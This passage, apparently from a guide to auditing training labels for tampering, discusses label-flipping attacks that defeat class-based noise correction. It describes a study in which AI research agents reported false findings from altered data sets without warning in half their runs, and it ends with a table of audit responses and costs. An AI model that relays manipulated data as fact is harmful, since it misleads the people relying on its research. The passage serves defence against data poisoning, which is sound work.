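The correction assumes that errors depend mainly on an item's class. If an attacker reverses every label on one topic that makes up 10% of the data, the matrix will show a 10% error rate everywhere. The correction will then be far too weak on that topic and unnecessary on the others. Later methods instead learn how much weight to give each training example. One of these, MW-Net (the last row of Zeng and colleagues' results above), also needs a clean trusted set.

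### Comparing the set with other data sets

Related data sets provide another kind of independent check. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether AI agents doing research would notice that someone had altered a data set they found online, on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. The agents reported false findings without warning in 50% of 450 runs and flagged a problem in only 6%.

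The researchers then told the agents to be rigorous and carry out five checks: look for publications that used the data, examine signs of popularity such as downloads, look for statistical oddities, compare the data with related sets, and consider whether someone had manipulated the data. In 150 runs with these checks, the agents flagged the altered data 77% of the time and never reported a false finding without a warning. In three runs, they wrongly advised against using a genuine data set.

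Inconsistency with related data sets was the strongest predictor that an agent would rate a set as high-risk. Statistical oddities came second, well ahead of publications and popularity. But the agents based their ratings on the same five checks, so this result shows which checks influenced them most, not how accurate each would be alone.

The comparison also requires knowing which set to trust. Before the researchers added the checks, some agents that had found both the original and the altered version criticised the original. Honest data sets can also differ because their makers used different definitions or populations. For training labels, the developer could compare class shares, or train a classifier on each set and see where the two classifiers' predictions differ. A large difference would be a good reason to draw more audit labels from that part of the data.

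### What to do after the audit

The figures below are for the running example of 50,000 labels. The screening time comes from Dey and Islam, who found that calculating DINOv2's features a single time took about 8% as long as training their small image classifier. Screening with SPECTRE takes a full extra training run, because the developer must first train a model on the suspect labels.

| Result of the audit | What to do next | Approximate cost |
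|---|---|---|
| Positive, with disagreement concentrated in a few batches | Freeze the data, confirm the pattern with new samples, relabel those batches, retrain and test | $360 to check five batches, $6,900 to relabel four, and one training run |
| Positive, with disagreement spread throughout | Freeze the data, screen every item, relabel or delete those flagged, retrain, test and audit again | 8% of a training run to screen, $2,500 to relabel 3,600 items, one training run, and $1,600 for a new audit |
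| Positive, but records show an honest cause such as new instructions | Relabel the affected items under the final instructions | $690 per 1,000 items |
| Negative | Train on the set, but check the file against the source list and test the model for rare or hidden tampering | Mainly the model tests, plus 8% of a training run for optional screening |
| Inconclusive because the sample is too small | Draw a new sample four times as large, which halves the sampling error | $6,300 |
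| Inconclusive because the rate of honest disagreement is uncertain | Have the same auditors label an untouched batch and the suspect set | $6,400 |
| Still inconclusive, and a mistake would be very harmful | Relabel the whole set or replace it | $34,500 to relabel |
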